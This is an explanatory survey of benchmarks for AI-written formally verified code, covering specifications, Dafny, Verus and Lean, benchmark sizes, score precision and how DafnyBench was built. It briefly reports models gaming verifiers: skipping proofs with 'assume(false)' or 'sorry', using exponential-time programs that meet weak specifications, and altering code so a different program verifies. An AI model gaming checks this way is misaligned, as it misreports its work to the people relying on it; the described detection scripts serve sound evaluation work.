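# Benchmarks for formal program verification: their size, their single-function tasks and their specifications

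## What a verified-code benchmark asks for and how it is scored

Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and distributed systems this way, but the work takes much more human labour than ordinary programming, and most software is not verified. Large language models can write programs and proofs, so researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure how much of that labour the models can take over. Published benchmarks range in size from 43 repositories in *Vero*, by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), to 12,504 specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), though these sizes are in different units.

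A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the inputs to the outputs. The *implementation* is the executable code that should meet the specification. The *proof* is whatever text, annotations or script a checking program, the *verifier*, needs to establish that the implementation meets the specification on every allowed input. A benchmark supplies some of these pieces, and the AI system must write the rest. The system solves the task if the verifier accepts the result.

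### The maximum of a list

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use a small example: find the largest number in a list of integers. The precondition is that the list is not empty, since an empty list has no largest element. For a list `xs` and a result `m`, the postcondition is

```
m ∈ xs   and   x ≤ m for every x in xs
```

The specification needs both halves. A program that always returned the first element would satisfy only the membership half, and one that returned the sum of the absolute values would satisfy only the upper-bound half. Together, the halves allow exactly one answer, because if `m` and `m'` both qualify, then both are in the list, so each is at most the other and they are equal. This specification doesn't include an algorithm for finding the number, although a specification could.

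Here are two implementations, in simplified notation. `a :: rest` means a list with first element `a` followed by the list `rest`.

```
maxRec [a]         = a
maxRec (a :: rest) = max a (maxRec rest)

maxFold xs         = foldl max (head xs) xs
```

The first function is a structural recursion that returns the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest. The second is a fold. It goes through the list keeping a running value, the accumulator, which starts as the first element and changes whenever a larger element appears. Both functions return 7 on the list [7, 3, 5].

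The recursion is easy to verify because the proof can follow the code. For a one-element list, the postcondition is immediate. For a longer list, the postcondition serves as the induction hypothesis, so we can assume that `maxRec rest` returns some `r` that is in `rest` and is at least as large as every element of it. The program then returns the larger of `a` and `r`, which is in the full list and is at least as large as both `a` and everything in `rest`.

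The same argument stalls on the fold. On [7, 3, 5] the program carries 7 into the tail [3, 5] and comes out with 7, which is not in the tail at all, so "the result is in the list" is false of the remaining computation. The proof needs a stronger auxiliary lemma, one about folds from any starting value:

```
for every init and every ys, the value r = foldl max init ys satisfies
r ∈ init :: ys   and   z ≤ r for every z in init :: ys
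```

Induction on `ys` now proves the lemma. If `ys` is empty, the result is `init`. If `ys` is `y :: t`, one step leaves a fold over `t` that starts from `max init y`. The lemma for the shorter list `t` applies to this fold because it holds for every starting value. The result is therefore `init`, `y` or an element of `t`, and it is at least as large as all of them. Setting `init` to the first element of the list gives back the original specification.

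The lemma is a fact about folds, and the specification alone gives a reader no reason to look for it. An AI system that writes the shorter program before the proof must then discover the lemma or discard the program. Li and colleagues therefore built an agent that plans the program and proof together. In every combination of three benchmarks and four models, it solved between 4.6 and 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler agents.

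### Solvers and proof checkers

How much of the proof the AI system must write depends on the verifier. Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, use an automatic solver for most of the reasoning. The Verus guide explains in *SMT solving and automation* that Verus turns a program and its specification into logical formulas called verification conditions. If these formulas are always true, the program meets its specification. Verus then passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which automatically searches for proofs of formulas about arithmetic, arrays and the like.

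The solver can prove simple facts about integers without help, but it cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. The programmer therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a property that is true before and after every pass. Suppose a loop computes the maximum of a list with a counter `i` and a variable `best`. A suitable invariant is that `best` is among the first `i` elements and that none of those elements exceeds it. The verifier checks that this holds on entry, when `i` is 1 and `best` is the first element, and that one pass of the loop preserves it. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so the invariant is now the same as the postcondition. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey, derives an invariant for the same problem by replacing the end of the array with the counter in the postcondition. The fold lemma serves the same purpose in the functional program.

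Annotations of this sort are often called hints, though they can be longer than the code. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) gives a Dafny method that finds the smallest element of an array. Its five-line body needs six lines of formal annotation. Assertions are the other common kind of hint. In the Verus example in *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), two `assert` statements give the solver intermediate facts to prove and then use. Rust's own `assert!` instead tests a condition while the program runs.

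A solver-based verifier can reject code that meets its specification. The Dafny tutorial gives two main causes of rejection: the code does not match the specification, or the property is true but the tool failed to prove it. It warns that telling the two apart can be difficult. No algorithm can prove every true formula of the kind Verus generates, and Verus also counts a proof as failed when Z3 reaches a fixed resource limit.

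Lean, a programming language and interactive theorem prover, instead requires an explicit proof. The user writes a script of tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler goals or prove it outright. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a term in Lean's core logic, and a minimal program called the kernel checks that term. A faulty tactic therefore cannot cause the kernel to accept a false theorem.

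*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of language as a trade-off between trust and automation. An accepted Dafny program is only as trustworthy as Z3, a very large piece of software with a history of bugs, whereas a small kernel checks Lean proofs. The paper also compares Dafny, Verus and Lean on matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 rounds of repair, solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Later in 2026, Li and colleagues reported 48.1% on the same 77 problems in Lean, using Claude Opus 4.7 with their planning agent and a limit of $30 and three hours per task. The model, agent and budget all changed between the two results, so much of the original gap was probably not inherent to Lean.

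### Proof and tests

Ordinary coding benchmarks run a program on a finite set of inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. If the fold above started its accumulator at 0 instead of the first element, it would still be correct on every list that contains a number of zero or more, and it would pass a test suite made of such lists. On [−3, −1] it would return 0, which is not in the list. A verifier would not accept this version, because the membership half of the postcondition is false for that input and so cannot be proved. Bursuc and colleagues cite a real error of this type, the Shellshock vulnerability, which remained in the Bash shell for 25 years.

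Verification is also stricter because a correct program without an acceptable proof counts as a failure, so a low score is weak evidence of bad code. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 189 Lean problems. With one attempt at each, o3 wrote code that passed the tests 72.6% of the time and proved supplied code correct 4.9% of the time.

Acceptance guarantees only what the specification covers. The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only the first. In an example from the Dafny tutorial, the postcondition for an absolute-value method requires only that the result be at least zero, so a method that returns 0 for every input verifies. This specification is weak, meaning that some incorrect program also satisfies it.

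Specifications also commonly omit running time. Li and colleagues noticed that agents could meet some specifications in VERINA and ALGOVERI with exponential-time programs, so they added written instructions about which algorithm to use. Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each program the verifier accepted used the requested algorithm and whether it cheated. This check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny score from 55.8% to 40.3%.

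A model that cheats on these benchmarks usually does so by bypassing the verifier. It can skip the proof with `assume(false)` in Dafny and Verus or `sorry` in Lean, which are legitimate commands for leaving gaps in unfinished work. Bursuc and colleagues use a script that inserts the model's text into the gaps in the task file, searches the text for such bypasses and runs the verifier. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again, with up to five attempts on most tasks and ten on the hardest set. The score is the share of tasks solved within that limit. Limits range from five attempts to three hours of agent time, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare.

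### Three kinds of task

In a *proof-only task*, the system is given the specification and the implementation and must supply the proof. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a binary search of a sorted array. Dafny accepts the code only with two invariants, which state that the search bounds stay within the array and that the value sought does not lie outside those bounds. A high score on such tasks shows that a system can work out why an existing program is correct, but it is no evidence that the system can design one. When the tasks come from already verified code, somebody has chosen an implementation that is feasible to prove correct.

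In a *code-and-proof task*, also called vericoding, the system is given only the specification and must write both the program and the proof. It can choose whichever program is easiest to verify, such as `maxRec` instead of `maxFold`, or a plain scan instead of the intended binary search. A success therefore shows that the system found and verified some program that meets the specification, but not that anyone would want to run it.

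Having to write the code as well as the proof can make a task easier or harder. For Vero, Ye and colleagues tested agents on the same repositories with and without the code supplied. Agents that wrote their own code sometimes avoided a hard proof by choosing a simpler implementation, but in the harder repositories their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere. On short Dafny programs, having to write the code seems to make tasks harder overall. Bursuc and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 completed 89% of DafnyBench's 782 proof-only tasks and 67% of 443 code-and-proof tasks derived from the same collection. The two sets are not identical, so the difference is only a rough guide.

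An *end-to-end task* starts from a description in ordinary language and requires a specification, an implementation and a proof. This is closest to what a user would want, but it is the hardest to score, because a system that writes its own specification can write one that is trivial to meet. VERINA prevents this by requiring a proof that the generated code meets the benchmark's *reference specification*, which is treated as correct.

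Ye and colleagues score the generated specification separately, by comparing it with the reference. On allowed inputs, a generated postcondition is sound if it accepts only outputs that the reference accepts, and complete if it accepts all of them. For the list maximum, "no element exceeds the result" on its own is complete but unsound, because it also accepts numbers larger than the maximum. Requiring the result to be in the list and strictly greater than every element is sound but incomplete, because no number meets both requirements. The evaluator first tries to prove each property and uses test cases when it cannot, so part of an end-to-end score may depend on finite testing.

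In 2025, o3 and o4-mini shared the best end-to-end result on VERINA, 3.2%, and proof was the bottleneck. Proof results soon improved. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 announcement by the company Harmonic that its Aristotle system had reached 96.8% on VERINA's proof-generation task, and in 2026 Li and colleagues reached 77.2% on code-and-proof with GPT-5.5. Neither newer figure is an end-to-end score, because both systems received the reference specification and didn't have to write one.

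## How large the existing benchmarks are

Most benchmarks for program verification have between 60 and 1,000 tasks. The early ones stayed small because people wrote much of the material by hand. For *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny, each with a specification and a description. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* added 153 more, now usually called dafny-synthesis. The team had first searched GitHub for reusable Dafny code and found only 188 repositories, none with specifications in ordinary language. Lohn and Welleck (2024) translated 201 statements about Haskell programs into Lean for *miniCodeProps*, and *AutoVerus* introduced Verus-Bench, with 150 proof tasks. *CLEVER* (2025) has 161 Lean problems, and Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) later audited all of them in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*.

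Larger collections reuse existing material, often with a language model to write or translate the specifications. *DafnyBench* took most of its programs from GitHub. *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) turned Python puzzles into the Lean benchmark FVAPPS, which Bursuc and colleagues later incorporated into their vericoding benchmark. Four more benchmarks from 2026 use contest and interview problems: *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026); *VeriContest* (2026); LCB-Pro-Dafny, from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026); and AEGIS, from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) started from property-based tests, which check a general property of a function on random inputs. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* pairs Python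 programs with Lean versions. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the problems from an annual contest for human verification experts.

Other benchmarks take their tasks from whole software projects. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), *VeriSoftBench* (2026) and RVBench require proofs about code in existing verified projects. Ye and colleagues report RVBench's size in their paper on Vero. Lean4Commit0, by Li and colleagues, draws on open-source libraries. *SWE-Proof* (2026), by Ma, Mikek and colleagues, adds formal specifications to real bug reports.

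The table gives each benchmark's main task. Many of the end-to-end benchmarks can also test a single step, such as the proof.

| Benchmark | Year | Language | Kind of task | Unit counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clover | 2023 | Dafny | check that code, specification and description agree | programs | 60 |
| dafny-synthesis | 2024 | Dafny | end-to-end | programs | 153 |
| DafnyBench | 2024 | Dafny | proof-only | programs | 782 |
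| miniCodeProps | 2024 | Lean | proof-only | theorem statements | 201 |
| Verus-Bench | 2024 | Verus | proof-only | programs | 150 |
| FVAPPS | 2025 | Lean | code-and-proof | problems | 4,715 |
| RVBench | 2025 | Verus | proof-only | proof tasks | 755 |
| CLEVER | 2025 | Lean | end-to-end | problems | 161 |
| VERINA | 2025 | Lean | end-to-end | problems | 189 |
| VerifyThisBench | 2025 | seven verifiers, including Dafny and Verus | end-to-end | tasks | 154 |
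| Vericoding | 2025 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | code-and-proof | specifications | 12,504 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 2025 | Verus | proof-only | proof tasks | 849 |
| VeriBench | 2025; 2026 | Lean | end-to-end, from Python code | programs | 113; 884 |
| VeriEquivBench | 2026 | Dafny | end-to-end | problems | 2,389 |
| AlgoVeri | 2026 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | code-and-proof | algorithms | 77 |
| VeriSoftBench | 2026 | Lean | proof-only | theorems to prove | 500 |
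| VeriContest | 2026 | Verus | end-to-end | problems | 1,006 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | 2026 | Dafny | code-and-proof | problems | 250 |
| FVSpec | 2026 | Lean | proof-only | challenges | 9,415 |
| Lean4Commit0 | 2026 | Lean | code-and-proof | libraries | 108 |
| Vero | 2026 | Lean | proof-only; code-and-proof | repositories | 43 |
| SWE-Proof | 2026 | Lean, Velvet, Nagini | end-to-end | bug reports and other issues | 500 |
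| AEGIS | 2026 | Lean | prove or refute | specifications | 11,533 |

### Disagreements about the counts

The papers give four different sizes for Clover. Sun and colleagues had 60 programs and expected to add more. DafnyBench's introduction gives 66, but the benchmark includes 62 of them. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives 63. Later additions may explain some of these differences. The original dafny-synthesis paper has 153 programs, while DafnyBench and DafnyPro both use 164.

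Bursuc and colleagues list the size of VerifyThisBench as 481, but that is the size of an easier variant in which the system receives part of the solution. The full benchmark has 41 challenges divided into 154 tasks. VeruSAGE-Bench's 849 tasks come from eight verified systems according to Ye and colleagues, and from nine according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026). The benchmark splits one project, Anvil, into two groups, so the count of nine probably includes it twice.

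More seriously, a benchmark's published size can be much larger than the number of its tasks that passed careful checks. Of the 12,504 vericoding specifications, 10,868 passed compilation and quality checks, and Bursuc and colleagues ran their experiments only on those. Dougherty and Mehta describe 1,083 of FVAPPS's 4,715 problems as curated and quality-controlled. VeriEquivBench supplies each problem with a weak specification that Dafny can verify the code against and a detailed one that usually fails verification. Zeng and colleagues report rigorously verified detailed specifications for only 161 problems, the same number as CLEVER contains.

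### Theorem-proving and coding datasets

Datasets of mathematical proofs are much larger than program verification benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues list 98,734 theorems in LeanDojo, drawn from Lean's mathematics library, and 183,000 in LISA, which uses the proof assistant Isabelle. LeanDojo is about 126 times the size of DafnyBench and about eight times the size of the vericoding benchmark.

This comparison exaggerates verification's shortage of test problems, because researchers use collections like LeanDojo largely to train theorem provers. Sets designed to test mathematical skill are about as small as the verification benchmarks. miniF2F, a set of competition problems, has 488 theorems according to Lohn and Welleck. PutnamBench, which draws on a university mathematics competition, has 672 problems in Lean according to Ganguly and colleagues, and 1,709 across three proof languages according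 to Bursuc and colleagues. The shortage in program verification is therefore mostly of training data.

Ordinary coding benchmarks can also be large. APPS has 10,000 problems and CodeContests has 13,610. These tasks need only a description and some tests, and programming websites already have both. A verification task also needs a formal specification, and researchers lose many problems when they try to add one. Zeng and colleagues started with 2,869 problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode and ended up with 2,174 in Dafny. Dougherty and colleagues could convert only 35% of their property-based tests into Lean.

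Two older collections come from formal verification itself. SV-COMP is an annual competition for automatic verification tools, with more than 33,000 tasks in C according to Dougherty and colleagues. Deng and colleagues explain that the competition fixes the safety properties in advance and involves no code generation. A typical property is that the program never reaches a certain error statement. SyGuS (syntax-guided synthesis) does require code, but usually a small expression that satisfies a logical constraint and follows a given grammar. Neither collection tests whether a system can write a whole program along with its proof. Still, 38 of the 150 programs in Verus-Bench are Rust translations of C programs from SV-COMP's 2021 dataset.

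### How precise a score is

The main statistical benefit of size is a smaller sampling error. Suppose the tasks are a random sample from some larger population of similar tasks, and a system solves a proportion `p` of `n` tasks. The 95% margin of error is then roughly

```
1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

The best agent on Vero fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories, so `p` is 0.63 and the margin is about 14 percentage points. The agent's success rate on similar repositories could plausibly be from 48% to 77%. A score of 50% has a margin of about 8 points on CLEVER's 161 problems, 4 points on a benchmark of 500, and 0.9 points on one of 12,504. Since `n` is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

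The formula covers only sampling error. These tasks are not a random sample of all software, so even a precise score on contest problems measures performance only on that kind of task. Wrong specifications add an error that doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows.

Small benchmarks are especially bad at ranking systems. In DafnyPro, Banerjee and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.43% on Clover and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100%. They count 39 Clover programs that contain loops, and 38 out of 39 is 97.4%, so they apparently scored only those programs. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just one more program than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

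Comparisons are more precise when both systems attempt the same tasks and the results are available for each task. Suppose system A solves 90 of 161 tasks and system B solves 80, a gap of 6.2 points. If these results came from two separate samples of tasks, the margin of error on the gap would be 10.9 points, and the lead could easily be chance. But if both systems attempted the same tasks, and A solved 15 that B failed while B solved 5 that A failed, the margin would be only 5.4 points, because the 141 tasks on which they had the same result cannot favour either system.

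Splitting a benchmark into categories makes the margins of error even larger. Vero has 13 repositories translated from formal languages and 30 from Python. A score of 50% would have a margin of about 27 points on the first group and 18 on the second, so only a very large difference between the groups could be detected.

The margin of error also depends on how many tasks the researchers run. Dougherty and colleagues tested three models on 200 of FVSpec's 9,415 challenges, 100 easy and 100 hard. A score near 50% on either set has a margin of about 10 points, which is wider than on CLEVER. Ganguly and colleagues ran their prover on 2,000 of the AEGIS specifications, which gives a margin of about 2 points. They allowed up to 30 minutes for each specification, or up to 1,000 hours of running time in total.

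Cost is the usual reason for testing on a sample. Lohn and Welleck kept miniCodeProps small because theorem provers make many calls to a language model for each problem. Agents have made testing more expensive. Li and colleagues set a limit of $30 per task. At that limit, AlgoVeri's 77 problems in one language would cost at most $2,310, but the full vericoding benchmark could cost about $375,000. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would cost at most $30,000 and give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

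Adding tasks of the same difficulty to a benchmark does little good once systems solve nearly all of the existing ones. Ganguly and colleagues' prover resolved all 189 VERINA tasks by proof or refutation. A thousand more tasks like these would measure a success rate near 100% more precisely, but would probably not do much to distinguish the best systems from one another.

### Tasks that are not independent

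The margin formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent. This is a poor assumption for Vero's 2,705 specifications, which belong to only 43 repositories. Specifications in the same repository share data types and functions, so an agent that cannot find a key lemma about one data structure may fail on every specification that involves that structure.

Statisticians call such groups clusters and describe the similarity within them by a correlation, `ρ`. If `ρ` is 0, two results from the same repository are no more alike than two from different repositories. If `ρ` is 1, an agent proves either everything in a repository or nothing. For `n` specifications in clusters of equal size `m`, the effective number of independent specifications is

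```
n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

Vero has an average of 63 specifications per repository. Assuming a `ρ` of 0.2, which has not been measured, the denominator is about 13.4, and the 2,705 specifications carry as much information as about 200 independent ones. The margin on a score of 50% grows from 1.9 points to 6.9. The result depends heavily on `ρ`. The effective number of specifications is about 660 if `ρ` is 0.05 and about 85 if it is 0.5. Repositories of unequal size would generally lower these effective numbers.

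Writing more specifications for the same 43 repositories would hardly raise the effective number, which cannot exceed 43 / 0.2, or 215, when `ρ` is 0.2. Doubling the number of repositories would double that limit.

Ye and colleagues give an agent credit for a repository only if it proves every specification in it, which keeps them from overstating their precision. They chose this rule for other reasons, including that easy specifications can inflate a partial score. Scoring whole repositories gives their result of 27 out of 43 a 14-point margin of error.

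SWE-Proof may have a similar problem. Its 500 issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Dougherty and colleagues note that SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories, and that 37% of the tasks concern Django, a web framework. Separate bug reports probably have less in common than specifications of one data structure, so a lower correlation seems reasonable. But even a correlation of 0.05 would make 500 issues spread evenly over 12 repositories equivalent to about 165 independent ones, and widen the margin of error on a 50% score from 4.4 to 7.6 points.

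Benchmarks made of short programs also contain clusters. In miniCodeProps, 63 of the 201 statements repeat the same properties for each of nine sorting algorithms. The 2026 version of VeriBench includes 227 pairs of security tasks, and each pair has a vulnerable and a safe version of a function. Many of the vericoding specifications are translations of one problem into several languages.

Copied code can inflate a count even more. When Dougherty and colleagues collected property-based tests from GitHub, they found 54,345, but only 8,314 were distinct. At least 42 repositories contained all or part of the test suite of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and these accounted for 39,386 of the tests. The final 9,415 FVSpec challenges come from 2,623 distinct tests, an average of about 3.6 per test, because the researchers kept alternative Lean translations of the same test. They marked the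 best translation of each test, so users can leave out the near-duplicates.

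## DafnyBench, collected from programs people had already verified

*DafnyBench*, which appeared in June 2024, named Clover and dafny-synthesis as the largest benchmarks of their kind, with only 219 programs between them. The team behind it wanted harder tasks as well as more of them. Every Clover program is a single function, and some of Clover's specifications repeat the algorithm. The team collected programs that people had already verified and published instead of writing new ones.

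### Two benchmarks made largely by hand

Sun and colleagues wrote the Clover programs to test a consistency checker. The checker compares a program's code, its formal specification and its description in ordinary language, and rejects the program if any two disagree. They started with the simplest case, giving each program one method (Dafny's name for an executable procedure) and no helper functions. Each of the 60 programs comes in five versions, one correct and four with a deliberate mismatch, such as a weakened postcondition. Dafny by itself accepts all four incorrect versions, because the code still meets the specification. With up to ten tries at each check, the checker accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 incorrect versions.

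The dafny-synthesis programs come from MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python exercises. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* describes how the researchers started with a hand-checked subset of 427 exercises, dropped 82 that relied on Python libraries or data types, and randomly chose 228 of the rest to limit costs. They translated 50 of these into Dafny themselves, which took about 220 hours even though they already had the Python solutions. GPT-4 attempted the other 178, with some of the hand-written programs as examples, and Dafny accepted 114 of its programs. Two of the researchers read these and judged that 103 had strong enough postconditions. With the 50 hand-written programs, that made 153 in total.

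At 4.4 hours per program, writing 782 programs by hand would take about 3,400 hours. GPT-4 was much faster, but the 75 exercises it failed were left out. The DafnyBench team warned that this could skew the collection towards problems that are easy for GPT-4.

Some hand-written programs were wrong too. Sun and colleagues ran their checker on the 50 hand-written dafny-synthesis programs. It could handle 33, and 6 of those were incorrect. Five had descriptions and preconditions that contradicted each other, and one had a postcondition that was too weak.

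### From 15,000 files to 782 programs

The DafnyBench team began with all the public Dafny files on GitHub from before the end of 2023.

| Step | Programs remaining |
|---|---|
| Download Dafny files from GitHub | about 15,000 |
| Remove near-copies | about 5,000 |
| Remove files that Dafny cannot verify, and Clover's own files | 1,112 |
| Remove files without postconditions or without hints | 556 |
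| Add 62 programs from Clover | 618 |
| Add 164 programs from dafny-synthesis | 782 |

To find near-copies, the team used a method called MinHash. It treats each file as a set of short, overlapping sequences of symbols, and defines the similarity of two files `A` and `B` as the share of their sequences that they have in common:

```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

If two files share 90 sequences and each has 10 of its own, their similarity `J(A, B)` is 90/110, or about 0.82. Comparing every pair among 15,000 files would take about 112 million comparisons, so MinHash gives each file a short fingerprint. A random hash function assigns a number to every sequence, and the fingerprint records the smallest number among the file's sequences. Every sequence in the two files combined is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the files have the same minimum exactly when both contain that sequence,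 so their minimums match with probability `J(A, B)`. The team used 250 hash functions, grouped files with matching fingerprints, and kept one file from each group. This catches copied files but can easily miss two students' separate solutions to the same exercise.

The team then ran Dafny 4.3.0 on each remaining file and discarded those that failed to verify. This step removed unfinished work, and probably also some programs that had verified under older versions, because Dafny 4.0 had broken backwards compatibility in March 2023. Of the 1,112 files left, 374 had no postconditions and 459 had no assertions or loop invariants. The team removed both groups, 556 files in total, so 277 files must have been in both. The team required a postcondition but not a strong one.

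To turn a program into a task, the team deleted every assertion and invariant from its code without marking where they had been. The model must return the whole program with enough hints for Dafny to verify it. It has up to ten attempts and receives Dafny's error messages after each failure. It must keep the preconditions and postconditions, and it may not use `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, which bypass the verifier. The original file's lemmas remain, so the model does not have to supply them.

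Banerjee and colleagues later found two problems with this procedure. The deletion script had damaged 70 of the 782 programs. In one, it deleted only the first line of a three-line invariant, leaving two lines of meaningless code. Repairing the 70 files raised the scores of two Claude models by 3.6 and 4.0 percentage points. The scoring rules also did not check whether the model had changed the code. In one case a model changed the starting value of a variable from `a+1` to `a`, so it verified a different program. Banerjee and colleagues now strip the hints from each answer with Dafny's own parser and require the remaining code to match the original exactly.

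Dafny verifies 208 of the 782 programs without any hints: 113 from GitHub, 23 from Clover and 72 from dafny-synthesis. A system that returned every program unchanged would therefore score about 27%.

### Program length and number of methods

DafnyBench programs average 1,916 characters, and the longest has 28,736. The hints average 261 characters. The benchmark has about 53,000 lines, an average of 68 per program, so the longest program probably has around 1,000 lines.

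Banerjee and colleagues give an average of 52.77 and a maximum of 41,375 lines of code. The maximum cannot be in lines, because one program of that length would raise the average to 52.9 even if the other 781 were empty. It is probably a character count, although it is larger than DafnyBench's own maximum. The other maxima in the same column, such as 745 for Clover's short textbook programs, also look like character counts.

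The 782 programs in DafnyBench have an average of 2.12 methods and a maximum of 42. They also average 1.40 lemmas and 1.03 functions, which in Dafny are mathematical definitions that specifications often use. The paper does not give the number of programs with more than one method, but it must be between 22 and 720. The average implies about 1,658 methods in total, which is 876 more than if each program had exactly one. A single program can account for at most 41 of those extra methods, so at least 22 programs must have more than one. The upper limit is 720 because the 62 Clover programs have one method each.

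A DafnyBench program with several methods may not test whether a model can make them work together, because the methods might be unrelated, as in a student's file of five separate exercises. Each program also fits in a single file, so the benchmark leaves out the dependencies between files that are common in larger projects.

### Why verified code is scarce

These benchmarks are small partly because people have published little verified code. *DafnyBench* estimates that verifying a program can easily take more than ten times as much work as writing it, and the tools are hard to learn. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took experts eleven person-years. By contrast, MBPP's exercises needed no proofs, so its creators could crowdsource them.

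The shortage also affected language models. In a pilot study, the dafny-synthesis team gave several of them its 50 hand-written problems. Code Llama, PaLM and some others produced no syntactically correct Dafny methods with specifications. GPT-4 produced verified methods for 16 of the problems.

Collecting code from GitHub takes less work than writing it, but it limits the benchmark to what people chose to publish. DafnyBench's GitHub programs come from about 120 repositories. Many appear to contain coursework, judging by names like `assertive-programming-assignment-1`, `CS494-final-project` and `dafny-exercises`. A few, such as `ironsync-osdi2023`, look more like research projects. With so much coursework, DafnyBench probably has too many textbook algorithms and several versions of the same exercise.

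Bursuc and colleagues split DafnyBench's files into single-method tasks for their own benchmark, and their similarity search marked 42.2% of the resulting 443 Dafny tasks as near-duplicates. Tasks from the same file can share definitions, so the split may have created some of these near-duplicates, and the proportion in DafnyBench itself could be lower.

Models may also have seen the answers during training. The original programs were already on GitHub with their hints, and the DafnyBench team has since published them again alongside the tasks. The team listed its source repositories so that developers could exclude them from training data, but it could not enforce this. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes new Dafny programs from online problem descriptions. The pipeline produced 76 programs from the first 200 LeetCode problems.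 A model could not have memorised the hints for these programs, though it may well have seen solutions to the problems in other languages.

AI is now making verified code less scarce. In November 2026, *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* presented 37 verified algorithms totalling more than 74,000 lines of Dafny, more than all of DafnyBench. They average about 2,000 lines and 60 lemmas each, and include Edmonds' blossom algorithm, a difficult method for pairing up the vertices of a graph. With so few programs, the collection would still make a small benchmark.

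Banerjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 31,000 examples collected from larger models' attempts at verification. It solved 68% of 197 DafnyBench programs kept out of training, about the same rate as the best model achieved on the full benchmark in 2024. If some of the 197 closely resembled programs in the training set, this score is too high.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

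| Date | System | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | no model | 26.9% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| September 2025 | at least one of seven models | 96.8% |
| January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |

In the first tests, GPT-4 Turbo came second with 59.8%. The best models solved about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and about 65% by the fifth, and further attempts added little. Success rates fell as programs became longer and needed more hints.

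Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original prompts and ten attempts per model. Their results table gives a success rate of 96.8%, which they round down to 96% in the text. This figure counts a program as solved if any of the seven models solved it. Dafny checks every answer, so a user could get this result by running all seven models and keeping whatever verifies. But this would take up to 70 attempts per program, so the figure can't be fairly compared with one model's result from ten attempts.

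GPT-5 scored only 72.0% in the same test, partly because of a limit on output length. Reasoning models often write a lot before they answer, and an attempt counted as a failure if the model still reached the limit after three retries.

Removing the programs that need no hints makes the improvement look larger. Assuming each model left those programs intact, Claude 3 Opus solved about 56% of the rest, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 85% and AxDafny solved 90%.

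Memorised answers could account for part of the rise, but DafnyPro shows that better methods also matter. Banerjee and colleagues raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 16 points without retraining it. Their system removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove, in case the rest are sufficient, and gives the model eight general proof strategies. One of these strategies is to add a line like this after a loop:

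```
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

The line asserts that an array is the same as its first `a.Length` elements. This is obvious to a person, but Dafny may not use the fact unless the program asserts it. The assertion connects the invariant, which describes the first `i` elements, to the postcondition, which describes the whole array. The strategies added 10 points, and repairing the damaged files added 3.6. The second gain came from improving the benchmark rather than the prover, so DafnyPro's score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

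*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the 2025 test, describes the improvement as progress in "localized" proof repair, meaning adding hints to an existing program. DafnyBench can measure little further progress of this kind, because Breen and colleagues' AxDafny agent solved 92.7% of its 782 programs, leaving only about 57 unsolved.

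## The vericoding benchmark, enlarged to 12,504 specifications by machine translation

A collection of code-and-proof tasks needs only specifications, whereas DafnyBench needed programs that people had already verified. Bursuc and colleagues could therefore use problems whose solutions nobody had verified. They had language models write the missing specifications and translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, which brought the total to 12,504 specifications.

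### The sources

The table shows how many tasks from each source passed the team's checks.

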